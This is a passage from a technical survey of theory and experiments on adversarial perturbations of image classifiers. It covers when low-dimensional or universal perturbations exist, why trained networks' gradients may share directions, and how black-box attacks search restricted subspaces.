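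The fall from 3,060 to 250 in the most robust networks is therefore equally consistent with their gradients sharing more directions or fewer. Gupta and colleagues found slowly decaying singular values for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which suggests that its gradients share fewer.

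## Theorems on when a small subspace contains adversarial perturbations

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows that a particular small subspace is worth searching when most gradients have a sizeable component in it and don't change too quickly as the attacker perturbs the input. The dimension of a class region isn't enough to determine whether a given subspace is worth searching. Two other theories explain perturbations that fool a classifier on most images without assuming that the gradients are aligned. One relies on shared curvature of the decision boundary, the other on how the data fill a class region.

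### Viable subspaces

The theory covers two-class models that predict by the sign of a function f. The attacker starts from an input with f(x) > 0 and wants to reach a point where f is zero or negative. Write η(x) for the unit gradient of f at x and P for the projection onto a subspace V. Dohmatob and colleagues call V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

‖Pη(x)‖ ≥ α for a share of at least 1 − δ of the positive inputs.

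The length ‖Pη(x)‖ is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction in V closest to it. For a linear classifier, the line along the weight vector is (1, 0)-viable. A random k-dimensional subspace is viable with α slightly below √(k/d).

Their eigenvector theorem links viability to the spectrum. Let V be the span of the top k eigenvectors of the uncentred gradient covariance, with captured share s. For any α below √s, the share of inputs with ‖Pη(x)‖ ≥ α is at least

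(s − α²)/(1 − α²).

The proof uses the average of the squared length ‖Pη(x)‖² over the inputs, which is s. The squared length is at most 1 for the fraction q of inputs that reach the threshold and below α² for the rest, so s ≤ q + (1 − q)α². Solving for q gives the bound.

If the top k eigenvectors capture half of the squared length, for example, at least a third of the inputs have a projection of 0.5 or more. No better guarantee is possible from s alone, because a third of the gradients could lie entirely inside V while the others have projections just under 0.5, and the squares would still average one half. In practice, the fraction can be much higher than a third. In the untrained network with one hidden layer discussed earlier, the mean direction also captures about half of the squared length, but nearly every gradient has a cosine of about 0.7 with it.

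The guaranteed share of inputs never exceeds s, so the theorem covers most inputs only when the subspace captures most of the squared length. For CaffeNet, the crude estimate above was that 100 singular vectors capture a share of about 0.27. If that is right, the theorem guarantees a projection of at least 0.1 for only 26% of the boundary normals. The projection onto a random subspace of the same size is typically 0.026.

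### Lower bounds on the fooling rate

In this theory, the fooling rate of V is the share of positive inputs that some perturbation in V, within the budget ε, can move into the negative region. The perturbation may differ between inputs. Even when V is a line, the attacker can choose the sign for each input, so a single fixed vector is guaranteed only half of the line's fooling rate.

For a linear classifier, V contains a successful perturbation exactly when the boundary distance is at most ‖Pη(x)‖ε. With a curved f, Dohmatob and colleagues replace the boundary distance with its first-order estimate, m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and limit how fast the gradient may change. Suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a step of length t along the best direction in V, the value of f is at most

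f(x) − pt + Lt²/2, where p = ‖P∇f(x)‖.

This expression reaches zero only if f(x) ≤ p²/(2L), and then it does so at some t no larger than 2f(x)/p. For an input whose projection is at least α, that is at most 2m(x)/α. The fooling rate of an (α, δ)-viable subspace is therefore at least the share of inputs with

m(x) ≤ min(αε/2, α²‖∇f(x)‖/(2L)),

minus δ. The first term says that the boundary must be close enough for the budget, and the second that it must be close enough for the gradient to remain a useful guide. Take an input with f(x) = 1, a gradient of length 1 and a projection of 0.5. If f were linear, a step of length 2 inside V would reach the boundary. With L = 0.1 the guaranteed length rises to about 2.8, and with L = 0.125 to 4. Above L = 0.125, the theorem no longer guarantees that any step works.

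The smoothness condition is necessary because every path inside V may miss the negative region, as in the earlier example of a ball attacked from outside. For a ball of radius 1 and a projection of 0.5, this happens when the input is more than 0.155 from the surface. A bound with only the first term would wrongly imply that the attack succeeds for a large enough ε. The second term gives the exact limit for the ball.

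The distribution of inputs' distances from the decision boundary matters as much as the subspace's alignment with the classifier's weight vector. For normally distributed data with unit variance and a linear classifier through the origin, 68% of inputs lie within distance 1 of the boundary. Perturbations of norm up to 2 in a subspace with a cosine of 0.5 to the weight vector can therefore change the classification of 68% of inputs. For ImageNet-sized inputs, a random subspace of 388 dimensions requires a norm of about 20 to reach the same rate, only 5% of a typical input's norm.

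The fooling rate also has an upper bound when f is convex. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so a step inside V can't lower f by more than the linear approximation predicts. If no gradient has a projection longer than α on V, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε. When all projections are equal and the budget is small enough for the smoothness condition, the two bounds differ only by a factor of two in the budget. Neural networks are generally not convex in their inputs, so V may contain adversarial perturbations that can't be detected from the gradients.

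### Applying the bounds to networks

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L exists. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a second bound for this case. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ within a radius R of each input and has a length of at least β on all but a share γ of inputs. For budgets up to R, the fooling rate is then at least the share of inputs with

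m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε,

minus δ + γ. The variation in the gradient comes straight off the alignment. If θ is a tenth of β, a subspace with α = 0.5 behaves as if α were 0.4, but a random subspace with α = 0.1 is left with no guarantee at all. (The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of α − θ/β. That can't be right, because for a linear classifier it would make every viable subspace as good as the whole input space.)

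Wide ReLU networks with random weights meet these conditions. For inputs of length √d, their outputs and gradients are both of order 1 in size, and the gradients are nearly constant near the input. A subspace with a fixed α therefore contains adversarial perturbations about √d times shorter than the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same properties to extend the theory for unrestricted attacks to random convolutional networks. In its proof sketch, the output is at most a in size, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which changes its sign. With these constants, the subspace bound would apply to any V where the gradient's projection onto V has at least 5/6 of the gradient's length.

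There is much less theory for trained networks. Dohmatob and colleagues extend their results to networks in which only the output layer is trained, and to two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, but they have no theorem for fully trained networks.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, cover ordinary gradient training of the first layer, provided that the training data lie exactly in a linear subspace. Training never changes the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to that subspace, so they keep their random initial values. Melamed and colleagues use these parts to construct a single direction along which a step flips the prediction for many inputs, with the sign and length of the step depending on the input. The theorem requires far more dimensions perpendicular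 to the subspace than hidden units. Even if the CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in 216 dimensions, the theorem would allow only eight hidden units.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on the small networks from their eigenvalue histograms, including the LeNet for the MNIST digits 0 and 8. Besides the attacks in random subspaces described earlier, they perturbed separate test inputs along each model's top eigenvector. In both cases, the measured fooling rates were at or above the predicted ones. They report the same result in an appendix for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained LeNet.

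The results are plotted without numbers, so it is hard to tell how close the bounds came to the actual rates. The main text calls them close, while the appendix says they may be too conservative for exact estimates in random subspaces. The plotted bounds also use θ = 0 and R = ∞, as if the gradient never changed around any input, so for a trained network the curve is a prediction from the linear approximation, not a guarantee. The tests suggest that this prediction is a usable lower estimate on small two-class problems. They don't establish that LeNet satisfies the theorem's conditions, and the theory doesn't yet cover models with more than two classes.

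### Shared curvature

An earlier theory gives the boundary's curvature the main role. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, first consider flat boundaries. If the boundary normals at all images lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and every image is at the same distance r* from the boundary, then some vector of length

√(e·m) · r*/δ

fools a share 1 − δ of the images with one sign or the other (e is 2.718…). They consider this too weak to explain what happens in deep networks, whose normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes. For instance, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2 give a length of 261r*, or about 13,600 for CaffeNet's typical boundary distance. The universal perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images had a length of only 2,000.

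Their second theorem makes no assumption about the normals. It supposes that there is a subspace S in which, for nearly all images, the boundary curves towards the image along most directions. Moving sideways in S then brings the boundary closer even if the movement is perpendicular to the normal. Let κ measure the curvature, so that after a sideways distance t the boundary has come closer by at least about κt². In units where r* = 1, a random vector from S fools a share of about 1 − δ of the images if its length is

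√(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

where m is the dimension of S. (If the curvature condition fails for some directions, their share also comes off the fooling rate.) The second term is the sideways distance at which the boundary has come closer by r*. The first allows for random vectors that happen to point away from the boundary, and it shrinks as m grows.

When the curvature is small, the first term can dominate. A perturbation of length 2,000 on CaffeNet is about 39r*, and for the second term alone to reach that length, κ would have to be about 1/1,500. With δ = 0.1, the first term falls to the same size only when S has about 9,000 dimensions. This is a worst case, in which the normals lie inside S. If S is nearly perpendicular to the normals, fewer dimensions are enough.

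In their main test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature matrices near 100 training images and took the span of the leading eigenvectors as S. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature along random directions in S was strongly positive when S had few dimensions. Random vectors from a small S fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length at which random noise fools it on most of them. Their 2016 algorithm has a similar rate but needs at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the leading boundary normals did worse.

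That comparison is the best evidence for curvature. The span of the leading normals captures more of the normals' squared length than any other subspace of its size, so it should have done better than S if shared normals were the whole explanation. The rate of nearly 85% also exceeds the 50% limit for random vectors at a flat boundary. But vectors from S may also work partly through the normals, since 200 highly curved directions contained about 41% of the squared length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations in the related CIFAR-10 measurement described earlier.

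The evidence for CaffeNet is visual. In cross-sections along the universal perturbation, the decision boundary curved towards the images, whereas along random directions it was almost flat. VGG-16's decision boundary also had mostly positive curvature along directions computed on CaffeNet. The 2017 paper reports no fooling rates for random vectors from a curved subspace of either ImageNet network.

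### A random direction in a compact region

Universal perturbations can exist even if neither the gradients nor the strongly curved directions are concentrated in a small subspace. A theorem in the preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues, absent from the published version, covers the case where the data uniformly fill a compact (closed and bounded) class region. In this case, a perturbation in a random direction fools the classifier on most points and is about √d times shorter than a typical data point.

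The simplest case is a class that fills a ball of radius 1. Adding the same vector v to every point shifts the whole ball, and only the points that land in the overlap of the ball and its shifted copy keep their class. For a shift of length ε, the overlap holds at most a fraction e^(−ε²d/8) of the ball's volume. When ε = 4/√d, this bound is 14%, and the exact fraction in high dimensions is about 5%. A shift of this length in any direction therefore changes the class of about 95% of the points in high dimensions.

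The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, at an average distance of about 1/d. The surface curves towards the points in every direction, so a sideways step of length t moves a point outwards by about t²/2, and a step of √(2/d) covers the average distance. Dohmatob and colleagues handle compact regions of other shapes with a classical rearrangement inequality, by which no region of a given volume overlaps more with randomly shifted copies of itself than a ball does.

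The gradients have an effective rank of d, as in the earlier ball example, but here any single direction is a universal perturbation. The existence of universal perturbations therefore doesn't prove that the gradients share directions.

### Whether images fill their class regions

Real images are much too far from the decision boundary for this explanation to work. If ImageNet images filled a ball with a radius equal to their average length, they would typically lie about 0.3 from its surface, but their typical distance from CaffeNet's decision boundary is 52. Under the same assumption, a random vector of length 500 would fool about 95% of images, but in the actual test a random vector of length 2,000 fooled 10%.

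Newer networks resist random perturbations too. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured the smallest step along the gradient that fools a network on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, at least one of them fooled ResNet-50 on only 2.5% of the attackable images and VGG-19 on 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, the rate for typical two-class networks was 41%, far above the 0.02% that the paper's bound for a flat boundary allows. Many CIFAR-10 images must be closer to the boundary than the gradient step suggested, or the boundary must curve towards them.

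Sutton and colleagues also show that the effect of random perturbations depends on the gap between the data and the boundary. In their model, two classes fill the two halves of a ball. If the halves touch, random perturbations of a fixed length cause a constant share of points to be misclassified in any dimension, but that share falls exponentially with the dimension if a gap of fixed width separates the halves.

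The data are also concentrated in few directions. According to Melamed and colleagues, 98 of the 3,072 principal components hold 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, as do 86 of 784 in MNIST. If the data were uniform in a ball, holding that much variance would take 90% of the components. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the data need not be uniform, as long as their density stays above some positive value throughout the region. Images don't meet this weaker condition either, since networks confidently classify vast numbers of noise images that never occur as data.

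The compactness assumption can fail as well. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of a class region is unbounded. This applies to the networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units in the tests above, but most convolutional networks are too wide for the result to apply. Restricting inputs to valid pixel values makes every region bounded, but a perturbation that merely pushes a pixel out of range would then count as successful.

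Random perturbations of the same length are therefore a useful control for any universal perturbation. If they also fool the classifier on most images, the universal perturbation's success isn't evidence of shared structure. CaffeNet's universal perturbation fooled it on far more images than random vectors did, so the perturbation must depend on something specific, such as shared normals or shared curvature. This control can't distinguish between those two. Sutton and colleagues prove that the same contrast arises with a perfectly flat boundary, where all the normals agree, and it also appeared in the LeNet experiment, which used vectors chosen for curvature.

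## Why trained networks should have gradients of low effective rank

The theorems about small subspaces assume that most gradients align with the subspace. Proposed causes of this alignment include the small number of outputs, a low-rank first layer and training data with a simple structure. The number of outputs limits only how many directions the gradients at a single image can span. A low-rank first layer and simple data can make gradients at different images share directions. There are proofs that training has this effect for some two-layer networks, but none for convolutional networks trained on photographs.

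### The number of outputs

As described earlier, Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial perturbations are low-rank by treating the network as linear close to the image. The smallest perturbation that makes the best rival class k tie with the correct class y is then

δ = m w/‖w‖²,

where w = J_k − J_y is the difference between the two classes' rows in the Jacobian J, and m = f_y(x) − f_k(x) is the gap between their scores. Like each step of a gradient attack, δ lies in the row space of a Jacobian, which has at most C dimensions for C classes.

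The proof applies to only one Jacobian at a time, and the row space can change between steps and between images. On CIFAR-10, the row spaces of 308 images, with ten rows each, could together span all 3,072 dimensions. On ImageNet, with 1,000 rows per image, 151 images could span the input space. The ball-shaped region described earlier is an extreme case, because its Jacobian has rank one at every image but its gradients across images point in every direction.

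Liu and colleagues also infer that adversarial training could save memory by storing each perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. This would require each perturbation to have low matrix rank when arranged as an image, and the bound doesn't imply that. For example, a classifier with one output has a Jacobian with a single row, and that row can be any image, including one of full matrix rank.

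### The first layer's row space

The first layer of a network multiplies the image by a weight matrix W, and all later layers depend on the image only through the product Wx. If f(x) = h(Wx), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = Wᵀ ∇h(Wx).

The gradient at every image is therefore a combination of the rows of W. If W has rank r, all gradients lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, a joint bound that the Jacobian argument doesn't provide. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) defines the rank of a function as the dimension of a subspace that contains its gradients at all inputs. Equivalently, the function doesn't change when the input moves perpendicular to that subspace.

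Trained weight matrices rarely have an exactly low rank, so the sizes of their singular values matter. Averaging the outer products of the gradients gives

average of ∇f ∇fᵀ = Wᵀ Q W, where Q = average of ∇h ∇hᵀ.

The spectrum of the gradients thus depends on the later layers as well as on W. For example, if W has singular values 1 and 0.1 but the later layers are ten times as sensitive to the weaker output, both directions contribute equally to the gradients. A nearly low-rank W therefore does not by itself guarantee that the gradients have low effective rank.

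Gradients can have low effective rank even when the weight matrix does not. The untrained network discussed earlier, with 784 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, had gradients with an effective rank of about 4. Its random weight matrix W is far from low-rank, since WᵀW has a participation ratio of about 89. The gradients are more concentrated than the weights because any two inputs activate many of the same hidden units.

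### What training adds to the first layer

In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W, the loss on a training image xᵢ depends on W only through Wxᵢ, so its gradient with respect to W is the outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the gradient with respect to Wxᵢ. Without weight decay, gradient descent therefore only adds linear combinations of training images to the rows of W. After training, the input gradient at any image is a linear combination of the random initial rows plus a linear combination of training images.

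The second part could still have as many dimensions as the training images span. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, show that in a two-layer network it starts out with far fewer effective dimensions. They prove that two rank-one terms dominate the gradient of the average training loss with respect to W. In input space, one term points along a sum of the training inputs, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is roughly the network's error on that input. The other points along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

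The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, fewer training inputs than dimensions, and one direction with extra variance. If the standard deviation along that direction grows more slowly than n^(1/4) for n inputs, the weight gradient is approximately rank one. Between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) it can be rank two, and above n^(1/2) the high-variance direction dominates. The results for smaller standard deviations require a smooth activation function. With ReLU units, the error-weighted term is weaker relative to the rest.

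One small step from random weights leaves W with full rank, so a weight gradient of rank two does not imply input gradients of effective rank two. But the error-weighted term of the step does add almost the same vector to the input gradient at every input, because each active unit contributes to it with the same sign. If this vector is as long as the random part of the gradient and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the gradients at two inputs in the untrained example rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the effective rank falls from about 4 to 1.8.

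The theorem covers a single step, but training takes many thousands. Sonthalia and colleagues found that when outputs were scaled by 1/m for m hidden units, the leading direction of the weight gradient stayed stable early in training, so successive steps would reinforce it. When outputs were scaled by 1/√m, the leading direction changed considerably, which would allow many directions to accumulate.

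They also computed weight gradients on real data. For MNIST, they estimated that the standard deviation of the leading direction grows as n^0.78, well inside the range where the high-variance direction dominates, and the measured spectrum matched this prediction. For CIFAR-10, they replaced the pixels with 512 features from a pretrained network, so that result does not apply to pixel gradients. In another study, most adversarial perturbations did not lie along the highest-variance components of the images, so the first steps of training are probably a poor guide to the final gradients.

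### First-layer weights and the average gradient outer product

A different line of work looks at the weights after training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that for any layer of a trained network,

WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ,

where the gradients are those of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. They call this the deep neural feature ansatz, and a later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. For the first layer, it is the uncentred covariance of the input gradients without scaling to unit length. By the formula WᵀQW, the ansatz holds exactly if the later layers are equally sensitive, on average, to all outputs of the first layer.

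The evidence comes from deep fully connected networks. The two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.97 on four tasks with 96-by-96-pixel photographs of faces, such as recognising a smile or a necktie. On 121 tasks with tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers, the median correlations were above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. Both choices reduce the influence of the random initial rows, but an attacker's gradients would still contain those rows.

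The ansatz relates two matrices but does not imply that either has low rank. A high correlation is also compatible with a heavy tail of small eigenvalues, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the correlation. For example, the face images have 27,648 values each, so a gradient covariance could have one large eigenvalue and 27,647 equal small ones. It can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a rank-one matrix even if the top direction captures only 4% of the gradients' squared length. Its participation ratio would then be about 600.

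Some of the examples suggest that the gradients share few directions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish trucks from planes after adding a small star to the upper left corner of each picture, gold for trucks and black for planes. Judging by the diagonals of both matrices, the network relied only on the star. The star's 7-by-8-pixel area contains 168 of the image's 27,648 values, so nearly all the gradients would lie in at most 168 dimensions. On the face tasks, they also kept only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries and trained new networks on those, which consistently improved accuracy in many settings. Any network that takes only these 553 values as input has gradients in at most 553 dimensions, whatever its architecture.

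In these examples, the useful features sit at fixed positions in the image. The star never moves, and a single mask covered the eyes in all the test photographs. If a feature can appear anywhere, gradients at different images may involve different pixels. For instance, a detector for an 8-by-8-pixel pattern on a 32-by-32 image has perpendicular gradients for any two positions that don't overlap. If the pattern appears equally often at the 16 positions of a regular grid, the effective rank is 16, although the network detects only one pattern.

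### Proofs and counterexamples for the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues prove a version of the ansatz for networks with L linear layers and no activation functions. If adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ equals Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁, and training follows the gradient in infinitesimal steps, then throughout training

W₁ᵀW₁ = (average gradient outer product)^(1/L).

With weight decay, the relation also holds in the limit for layers that start out unbalanced. Depth makes the gradient spectrum steeper than the weight spectrum. In a five-layer network, a ratio of 2 between two eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ becomes a ratio of 32 between the corresponding eigenvalues of the gradient matrix. But a linear network has the same Jacobian at every input, so its gradients span at most C dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks whose effective rank is in doubt.

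The relation can fail once a network has ReLU units. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. The smallest ReLU network that computes this function has W equal to the identity matrix (up to scaling of the units), so WᵀW has two equal eigenvalues. The gradient matrix has eigenvalues 3/4 and 1/4, so no power of it is proportional to the identity. Its participation ratio is 1.6, compared with 2 for WᵀW.

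Another of their examples shows that a simple task doesn't guarantee simple gradients. Let

f(x) = cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂.

For n = 10, this function never differs from x₂ by more than 0.1, so it would closely approximate a target that depends only on x₂. But its slope along x₁ reaches 10, and on average about 98% of the gradient's squared length lies along x₁. So a network can make accurate predictions while its gradients point mostly in directions irrelevant to the task.

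Tansley and colleagues used weight decay to train ReLU networks with two to five layers on a function of 20 inputs, constructed to vary in only five directions. The singular values of the trained first layer reflected the function's low rank, more closely with 8,192 training points than with 2,048.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, call the ansatz an educated guess without a theoretical basis and derive an alternative from the conditions for a minimum of the training loss. Those conditions also bear directly on the rank of the gradients. With weight decay of strength λ, the loss gradient and the decay term cancel at a minimum, so for a fully connected first layer

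λW = −average of eᵢxᵢᵀ.

The rows of W are then combinations of training images, with nothing left of their random initial values, so all input gradients lie in the span of the training images. This is exact for networks of any depth if training reaches a minimum. The bound is weak on its own, because the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can span all 3,072 dimensions, but it becomes useful if the images lie close to a smaller subspace.

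### Convolutions and patches

Image classifiers usually begin with a convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position. The matrix W that represents this convolution on the whole image contains a shifted copy of each filter for every position. On CIFAR-10, a single 3-by-3 filter gives 1,024 rows, and three different filters can span all 3,072 input dimensions. A set of filters with rank 3, out of a maximum of 27 for colour images, therefore need not limit the rank of the gradients.

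The evidence for fully connected networks therefore doesn't carry over directly. Tansley and colleagues note that Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found support for the ansatz in convolutional networks and transformers. But convolutional filters multiply patches, so for 3-by-3 colour filters WᵀW is a 27-by-27 matrix. This matrix can describe which patterns within a patch the network responds to, but not which directions in the space of whole images are shared.

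The same limitation applies to low-rank weight gradients. Sonthalia and colleagues extend their result to convolutions and conclude that the gradient for a filter lies, apart from a small error, in a subspace of at most two dimensions. But changing a filter along one direction changes the rows of W at all positions, which on CIFAR-10 can add about a thousand directions in image space.

A vision transformer typically cuts an ImageNet image into 196 patches of 768 values each and multiplies every patch by the same matrix. If this matrix had rank 20, the gradients for all images would lie in a single subspace of at most 196 × 20 = 3,920 dimensions, out of 150,528. That is still many more dimensions than the number of directions usually proposed for an attack. Filters that respond mainly to smooth patterns would also tilt the gradients toward low-frequency directions, which attackers can search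 without knowing the model.

### Clustered and nearly orthogonal data

Other proofs derive shared directions from the fact that gradient-based training tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The most direct result is for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, training in infinitesimal steps leads to a network of rank at most two with a linear decision boundary. All gradients therefore lie in the same two-dimensional subspace, and the boundary has the same normal everywhere.

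For training in finite steps, they show that the first step already reduces the rank drastically if the initial weights are small enough. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, prove that the stable rank converges to 1 for leaky ReLU units and stays below a constant for ordinary ReLU units. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank of K limits the participation ratio of WᵀW to at most K², so these results limit how evenly the weights can spread over many directions.

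Near-orthogonality is a strong assumption because it requires fewer training inputs than dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) assume instead that the centres of clusters are nearly orthogonal, so each cluster can contain many inputs. Their data consist of k clusters, each labelled positive or negative, with centres μⱼ of length √d.

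They compare two kinds of two-layer ReLU network that classify such data correctly. The first is a network they construct by hand, with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit is active only for inputs from its own cluster, so the gradient at an input points along the centre of that cluster. With equally common clusters and perpendicular centres, the gradients have an effective rank of k. The second is any network that gradient training converges to. Frei and colleagues prove that for most inputs, a step along the single direction

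y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k

changes its prediction, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j (1 or −1). The sign of the step depends on the input's label, and its length is at most of order √(d/k) if both labels are reasonably common. The direction depends only on the data, so it works on every network that training can converge to, whatever its width.

They explain the difference with a linear classifier whose weight vector is this sum divided by d. This classifier also separates the clusters, but it is sensitive to all k centres at every input. Suppose that d = 10,000, k = 100, the centres are exactly perpendicular and the clusters have no spread. The linear classifier changes its prediction after a step of length 10, while the hand-built network's output doesn't reach zero until a step of length 50. The hand-built network, which is more robust, has an effective rank of 100, compared with 1 for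 the linear classifier.

However, the trained network need not be linear. The proof shows that it is sensitive to all the centres, as the linear classifier is, which makes a universal direction possible. But the proof doesn't establish how much of the gradients' squared length lies along that direction, and earlier examples showed that a perturbation can fool a classifier on most inputs even if this share is tiny. Photographs don't form clusters of this kind either, so the theorem is best read as evidence that training can lead to a shared direction even when a solution with separate directions exists.

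### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training can also leave random directions in the weights. In the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues, as described earlier, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to the data subspace keep their random initial values. If k of m hidden units are active at an input and ℓ of the d dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has a length of at least

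√(kℓ/(2md))

with high probability under standard initialisation. Suppose that the CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the 216 dimensions that hold 95% of their variance, and that half of the units were active. The bound would then be 0.48 regardless of how long training lasts or how many units the network has.

This leftover part spreads the gradients over more directions. It is a sum of random vectors, one for each active unit, so it can vary in as many dimensions as there are hidden units. But it has a shared component, because different inputs activate some of the same units. If all units are active equally often, the average leftover gradient is parallel to the universal direction that Melamed and colleagues construct. If each unit is also active for half of the inputs, independently of the others, the component along this direction accounts for about half of the leftover part's squared length,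 and the rest is spread over many directions. Untrained weights therefore give the spectrum a heavy tail, but not necessarily a high participation ratio.

Weight decay gradually removes the leftover part. With step size η and decay strength λ, T steps multiply this untrained part of the weights by (1 − ηλ)^T. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 78,000 steps, which are common values for CIFAR-10, this factor would be about 1/50 if the step size stayed constant. The gradients of a fully connected network would then lie almost entirely in the data subspace, and their joint rank would hardly exceed its dimension.

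Smaller initial weights have a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. When they reduced the first layer's initial weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the 32-dimensional subspace were almost unaffected. This fits the idea that the perpendicular part of the gradient comes from the initial weights.

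The results for exact subspaces apply only roughly to photographs. The remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 dimensions, so training still changes the weights in those dimensions, but more slowly. Convolutions probably leave fewer weights untrained, because a 3-by-3 colour filter has only 27 weights and the patches in a large set of photographs vary in all 27 dimensions.

### The Householder expansion

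In August 2026, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* gave another reason to expect few directions at each image, based on the ReLU units themselves. A ReLU layer sets the negative entries of a vector z to zero. If v is the unit vector along the negative part of z, this is the same as a projection:

max(0, z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For example, z = (3, −1, −2) has the negative part (0, −1, −2), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0). Replacing every ReLU layer in this way turns a network with L affine layers into a product of matrices. Multiplying out the product gives

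f(x) = F₀x + F_σx,

leaving out the constant terms. F₀ is what remains of the network when all ReLU layers are removed, so it is the same for every image. F_σ depends on the image and has a rank of at most L − 1, because each of the L − 1 ReLU layers contributes only one direction v.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the image-dependent term spans seven directions in a 784-dimensional space. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations made most of them fail, while removing seven random directions had little effect. The paper also reports that a direct attack along each of the seven directions, with several step sizes, succeeded on 7.79% of images, compared with a median of 1.88% for random vectors. The seven directions are therefore relevant to attacks, but AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, succeeded on 28.01% of images with smaller perturbations.

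Like the Jacobian argument, the rank bound applies to each image separately. Each image has its own seven directions, so 112 images could together cover all 784 dimensions. The expansion also differs from the gradient, so a small rank for F_σ doesn't directly limit the gradients, even at a single image. In the example above, suppose the next layer adds up the three entries. The gradient of this sum with respect to z is (1, 0, 0), because only the first unit is active. The expansion with v held fixed gives (1, 0.4, −0.2). Both give the correct output of 3 at z, but they predict different changes when z moves.

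The fixed matrix F₀ is a more likely source of shared directions. Its row space is the same for all images and has at most C dimensions, or ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the untrained two-layer network, where each unit is active half of the time, the mean gradient is exactly half of F₀ and accounts for about half of the gradients' squared length. To find out whether F₀ matters as much in trained deep networks, one could measure how much of the squared length of held-out gradients lies in the row space of F₀. The paper doesn't report this share or how many dimensions the seven directions span when pooled over many images.

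## Searching in subspaces fixed in advance

An attacker can narrow the search for a perturbation without computing any model's gradient. Photographs consist mostly of smooth patterns, and if a classifier responds mainly to such patterns, its gradients should be partly smooth too. Between 2018 and 2020, several attacks used this idea by searching only among smooth perturbations or combinations of real photographs. Most of them needed 30% to 70% fewer queries on ImageNet. Their subspaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so this reduction is weak evidence that gradients share only a few directions.

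### Random directions in fewer dimensions

The restricted attacks still measure the slope of the loss along q random vectors, but they draw these vectors from a smaller space. The attacker chooses k perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_k in advance, draws k random numbers w₁, …, w_k, and probes along

u = w₁e₁ + … + w_k e_k.

The benefit depends on the captured share s of the subspace. The squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient averages q/d in the full space and qs/k in the subspace, so the restriction multiplies it by

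s · d/k.

For a random subspace, s averages k/d and the factor is 1, so reducing the dimension doesn't help by itself. But if 2,352 directions contain 40% of the squared length of an ImageNet gradient, the factor is about 26, and 100 probes give a cosine of 0.13 instead of 0.026. If every step of the attack has the same length, the loss rises in proportion to the cosine, so the attack needs about a fifth as many steps.

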